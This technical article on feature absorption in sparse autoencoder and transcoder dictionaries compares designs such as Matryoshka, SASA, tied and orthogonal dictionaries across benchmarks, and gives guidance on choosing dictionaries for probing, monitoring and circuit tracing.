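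Neither transcoder graphs nor neuron graphs were better in every respect. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders gave higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. After a small amount of extra training, a model that used only its most active neurons predicted the original's output more closely than one that used transcoders, though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Neurons responded to several unrelated concepts when they fired weakly. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent's strongest example contained the right phrase 76 per cent of the time. For neurons, it almost never did. Latents for such specific phrases are plausible absorbing latents, so a neuron graph may avoid some absorption because it has no units for such concepts. It would then also omit steps that depend on them.

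The comparison also raises doubts about how far to trust specific latents. Those that didn't match a neuron varied more between training runs. In transcoders with 32,000 latents, about 30 per cent had a close match in a second run, but in those with a million, only about 2 per cent did. An absorbing latent in one transcoder may therefore have no counterpart in another trained on the same model. Rebuilding the graph with a second transcoder is a useful check, because the model's mechanism stays the same and any change in the explanation must come from the transcoder.

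Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neuron-like latents in one layer of Gemma 3 4B typically fired about a third as often as the neurons they matched. Some of the missing activity may be due to absorption, and some may be the neuron's responses to unrelated concepts, which a good latent should leave out. Labelled examples where the neuron fires but the latent doesn't would distinguish the two.

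## Choosing a dictionary that absorbs less

Some dictionaries absorb much less than others, so choosing carefully can avoid part of the problem. Most people use published dictionaries and can choose the width (the number of latents), the L0 and the layer. Anyone training a new dictionary can also choose a design meant to reduce absorption.

### Width, L0 and layer

Karvonen and colleagues measured first-letter absorption in dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption rose with width in every design they trained, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design described below. The Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have up to a million latents, show the same trend in both Gemma models. Absorption fell as L0 rose. Both results fit the sparsity explanation. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents that can take over a general one's direction, and a higher L0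 lets the parent's latent and the child's fire together.

A narrower or less sparse dictionary has costs of its own:

| Change | What tends to improve | What tends to get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer latents | Absorption, separation of concepts | Reconstruction, automated interpretability scores, hedging |
| Higher L0 | Absorption, recall, reconstruction | Precision, ease of interpretation |
| Later layer | Probing with a few latents | Removing knowledge by changing latents |

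Hedging is the main reason not to choose the narrowest dictionary available, because it is worst in small dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of hedging in synthetic data. When they made the features more strongly correlated, most dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but their latents became slightly worse classifiers.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests. Paulo and colleagues' results varied widely between layers, which shows that the layer can matter as much as either setting.

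These trends may not hold for every model. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small and found that average first-letter absorption rose with L0. As L0 increased from 60 to 240, absorption rose from 11.6 to 23.1 per cent in TopK dictionaries and from 9.1 to 32.4 per cent in BatchTopK ones. Width had no consistent effect. Model size may explain the disagreement, because Karvonen and colleagues also found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M, another small model. They suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly.

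### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka dictionary orders its latents and groups them into nested subsets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a version whose subsets are the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the subsets, so the first 128 latents are trained to reconstruct each activation without the others. This encourages the dictionary to represent common, general concepts in the smallest subset and specific ones in later latents.

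In the earlier example with a parent direction p and a child direction c, suppose the smallest subset contains the parent's latent but not the child's. On the input p + c, a faithful parent latent outputs p, and the subset has a squared error of 1 because c is missing. If the child's latent has absorbed p, the parent's latent is inactive, so the subset outputs nothing and its squared error is 2. Absorption still makes the full dictionary sparser, but it now adds 1 to the subset's squared error every time the child appears. This penalty disappears if both latents are in the smallest subset.

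The small subsets in a Matryoshka dictionary have too few latents for the features they need to represent, so the dictionary may replace some absorption with hedging.

### Tied weights and orthogonality penalties

A tied dictionary uses the same direction for a latent's encoder and decoder. In toy models, tying prevented absorption by ruling out the usual absorbing pair of latents. If a tied parent latent had −c in its encoder, where c is the child feature's direction, its decoder would also add −c to the reconstruction, and another latent would have to cancel it.

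The two-feature example shows when tying is enough. A tied dictionary could instead use the directions (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2, which also reconstruct both inputs exactly. On p alone, both latents fire, and L1 is 1.41 rather than the faithful pair's 1. On p + c, only the (p + c)/√2 latent fires, and L1 is 1.41 rather than 2. When p occurs on 25 per cent of inputs and c on 5 per cent, the mixed pair has an average L1 of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the faithful pair, so the L1 penalty favours the faithful pair. But if the child appears in more than about 41 per cent of the parent's cases, the mixed pair has the lower L1, and tying no longer protects the parent's latent.

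Tying could also do harm in a real model, where features overlap and a separate encoder can help cancel the interference. The SAEBench dictionaries can't be used to test this, because their encoders and decoders match at the start of training but can then change independently.

OrtSAE, a 2025 design for orthogonal sparse autoencoders, instead uses an orthogonality penalty, which raises the training loss when decoder directions overlap. In the two-feature example, the decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the absorbing pair and 0 in the faithful pair, so the penalty applies only to the absorbing pair.

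Absorption in a language model is harder to distinguish from ordinary overlap between features. The latent that absorbed "starts with S" on the word "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, and unrelated features can overlap by that much. In SynthSAEBench, the 16,384 feature directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 with their nearest neighbours, even though the designers pushed the directions apart. A penalty strong enough to prevent an overlap of 0.12 could therefore distort latents for features that do overlap. Neither SAEBench nor the GPT-2 comparison by Dalili and Mahdavi includes a dictionary with this kind of penalty.

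### Subspace-aware dictionaries

Dalili and Mahdavi build on evidence that some features need several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, for example, the representations of the twelve months form a ring, which no single direction can describe. A standard dictionary represents such a ring with many latents, each covering a small part of it.

The subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) replaces single latents with groups of six or eight that switch on and off together. On each input, the dictionary keeps the groups with the strongest responses and sets the others to zero. The latents in an active group can take any values, so one group can represent all twelve months. A penalty also discourages each group from using more dimensions than its feature needs.

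SASA limits the number of active groups rather than active latents, which removes one incentive for absorption. If a single group contains both the parent direction p and the child direction c, it can write p on one input and p + c on another. It counts as one active group each time, so leaving out p would not reduce the count. If the child has its own group, that group can still absorb p and make the parent's group unnecessary.

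Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution to an idealised version of their training problem puts a multi-dimensional feature in a single group. The proof covers a feature that appears alone, and they leave overlapping features to future work.

### Letters and concept families in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three designs that use single latents, training all four on the same 300 million tokens. Each dictionary had 24,576 decoder directions. They measured absorption on first letters and on ten concept families: weekdays, months, seasons, countries, US cities, languages, numbers, colours, directions and animals.

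Average absorption is a projection score like SAEBench's, and full absorption is the share of cases where the main latents are silent and another latent supplies the direction. Both measures require the other latents to supply at least 40 per cent of the direction, which makes them stricter than SAEBench's published settings. The results at an L0 of 120 were:

| Design | Performance kept | Letters, average | Letters, full | Families, average | Families, full | Automated interpretability |
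|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 83.2% |

"Performance kept" measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations. A score of 0 per cent matches setting the activations to zero, and 100 per cent matches the original model. SASA loses 1.3 per cent, about three times as much as TopK, though its score looks close to the others.

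The family results are some of the broadest evidence that absorption extends beyond spelling, but single figures understate their uncertainty. The TopK average of 52.7 per cent, for instance, had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three random seeds. The test also measures projections, so it can't show that the model uses the direction.

Part of SASA's advantage comes from how its units work. In the family test, Dalili and Mahdavi compared a whole group of six SASA latents with individual latents in the other designs. In the first-letter test, they scored SASA's latents individually, but those latents are rarely at exactly zero while their group is active, so the design itself makes full absorption less likely.

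SASA's advantage also depends on L0. At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had slightly less first-letter absorption than SASA. At 240, SASA's average family absorption was 45.7 per cent, but its full absorption was 0.8 per cent. This means the main groups usually activated but contributed too little of the concept's direction.

On Mistral-7B, first-letter absorption averaged 25.9 per cent for SASA and 66.1 per cent for a published SAE. The comparison wasn't matched, because the published SAE had twice as many decoder directions and a much higher L0, and was trained on twice as much text.

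### Whether less absorption makes latents more useful

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the units that detect a family also reveal which member is present, such as which weekday a text mentions. A linear classifier identified the member correctly 86.2 per cent of the time using one SASA group, compared with 68.9 per cent using up to six latents from the best of the other designs.

This improvement may come from the groups themselves rather than from lower absorption. In SASA dictionaries with 12,288 decoder directions, raising L0 from 60 to 120 increased average family absorption from 5.5 to 25.5 per cent, but accuracy on this task hardly changed (from 77.7 to 78.2 per cent). The task also differs from finding every mention of a weekday, where absorption should do the most damage.

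SAEBench offers a wider comparison, covering over 200 dictionaries of seven designs: ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, P-Annealing and Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with L0 values from about 20 to 1,000.

One of the benchmark's tests, spurious correlation removal, resembles a practical use of latents. The researchers train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies where every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier learns gender as well as profession. They then set a small number of gender-related latents, usually 20, to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain from training a classifier directly on profession. An absorbing latent, such as the earlier one for "actress", would leave some of the bias.

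Matryoshka dictionaries did best on this test, on absorption and on probing with a single latent, at L0 values of about 40 to 200. They beat the other designs by 30 to 40 per cent on absorption and spurious correlation removal, but their reconstruction was worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK at the same L0. As dictionaries grew, most designs became worse at removing spurious correlations, while Matryoshka generally improved.

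These results suggest that less absorption helps when removing a concept by switching off a few latents. They can't isolate the effect of absorption, because a Matryoshka dictionary also splits concepts differently. The Matryoshka dictionary's advantage on spurious correlations didn't appear in Pythia-160M, and in GPT-2 it had the most first-letter absorption of the four designs that Dalili and Mahdavi compared.

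Absorption is less closely linked to classification performance. ReLU dictionaries absorbed more than any other design in SAEBench, yet wide ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores. Scores on that test fell within a narrow range, so they are a poor basis for choosing between designs.

Simple baselines still beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks. Single latents beat single coordinates of the activation, but a single coordinate is a weak baseline, with a probing accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Supervised methods are stronger, and one that learned its own directions from labelled examples scored 0.87 on a test of editing one fact about a city or person without disturbing others.

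### Recall when the true features are known

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so SAEBench can't show how often a latent misses its feature. SynthSAEBench uses synthetic features, which makes these misses measurable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on it at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. The activations contained an average of 34 active features.

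Matryoshka dictionaries again had the best latents but relatively poor reconstruction. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88, which implies an average recall of at least 0.79, the value if precision were perfect. The best dictionary's latents could therefore miss up to about a fifth of their features' appearances. The logistic-regression probes had an average recall of 0.968, so they missed only about 3 per cent.

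Matching Pursuit dictionaries reconstructed the activations best but had poor latents, so good reconstruction can be misleading. Their encoder chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these dictionaries' reconstruction improved but their latents got worse. The dictionaries seem to have used accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations.

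The ranking of designs stayed broadly the same when the researchers used a deeper hierarchy of features. That supports choosing Matryoshka for hierarchical concepts, at least where each concept has one direction. The benchmark has no ring-shaped features like the one Mistral-7B uses for months, so it doesn't test the case SASA was built for.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

A benchmark score means little unless a dictionary that has learned nothing useful would score much lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by restricting what dictionaries could learn. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared fully trained dictionaries with three kinds of baseline:

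- With a *frozen decoder*, each latent writes a random direction that training can't change.
- With a *frozen encoder*, each latent responds to a random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and decoder.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each latent starts with a random decoder direction and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

The table gives typical scores. The reconstruction figures are for JumpReLU dictionaries at an L0 of 160, and the others are mostly for BatchTopK dictionaries at an L0 of 160 or more.

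| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.70–0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Soft-frozen dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics can't establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics rather than a judgment against SAEs.

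The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it while staying within the limit. The main latent for "starts with S" in Gemma-2-2B matched its probe about as closely, so a soft-frozen dictionary could have learned many of the same features.

The stricter baselines are more informative, but each suits different tests. Probing depends only on when latents fire, and a dictionary with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its score of 0.70 isn't surprising. The proper control for probing is the frozen encoder, which scored 0.65, the same as Karvonen and colleagues report for single coordinates at that layer. Training therefore raised probing accuracy by only about 0.05 to 0.07 over a search through tens of thousands of random directions.

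These four tests don't include absorption, so they don't show how a random dictionary would score on it. Comparisons of absorption scores should include a frozen dictionary as a control, especially with SAEBench's settings, which count even very small contributions from other latents. Spurious correlation removal has passed a related check. SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a Pythia model with random weights scored much worse on that test than SAEs trained on the real model.

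Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When feature frequencies varied realistically, the dictionaries explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mostly those that occurred most often. Absorption can't explain these failures, because the features were independent.

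The test was probably harder than a real dictionary's task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the typical overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour as √(ln N / D) for N features in D dimensions. By that formula, features overlap about 2.5 times as much in this test as in SynthSAEBench. The low recovery rates are therefore more useful as evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct well with bad latents than as an estimate of how many features published dictionaries miss.

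### Matching the dictionary to the task

When labels are available, a dense probe is still the best choice for classification, whatever the dictionary design. For a classifier made of named latents, a reasonable first choice is a Matryoshka dictionary with an L0 of about 50 to 150, if one exists for the model. The evidence for this comes mainly from Gemma-2-2B and synthetic data, and the GPT-2 results are a reason to try a BatchTopK or TopK dictionary as well. Comparing the dictionaries on a few hundred labelled examples of the actual concept is a better guide than any published score. For a k-sparse probe with many latents, the highest L0 available is a good starting point, as it was in the 113-dataset comparison.

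For monitoring, the dictionary should support a dense probe rather than replace it. A higher L0 makes silent misses less likely but causes more false alarms. An operator shouldn't choose a dictionary by its first-letter score, because rankings can change with the concept. In GPT-2 at an L0 of 120, Matryoshka had the most absorption on letters but the least of the three single-latent designs on concept families. Its ranking on deception or harmful intent could differ again. SASA's low rate of full absorption makes it promising for monitoring, but it has been tested only on everyday concepts such as weekdays and colours.

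For circuit tracing, the evidence is indirect because these comparisons use SAEs, while most attribution graphs use transcoders. Transcoders seem to absorb about as much as SAEs, and Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for saying "during" became less general in larger transcoders. A moderately sized transcoder is therefore a sensible starting point, as long as its error nodes don't account for too much of the output. Repeating the graph with a wider transcoder shows which nodes depend on the dictionary. If a general node in the smaller graph becomes several specific ones in the larger graph, absorption or splitting may be responsible. The smaller dictionary may also have merged separate features through hedging, so the researcher should test the concept's direction in the original model before deciding which graph to trust.
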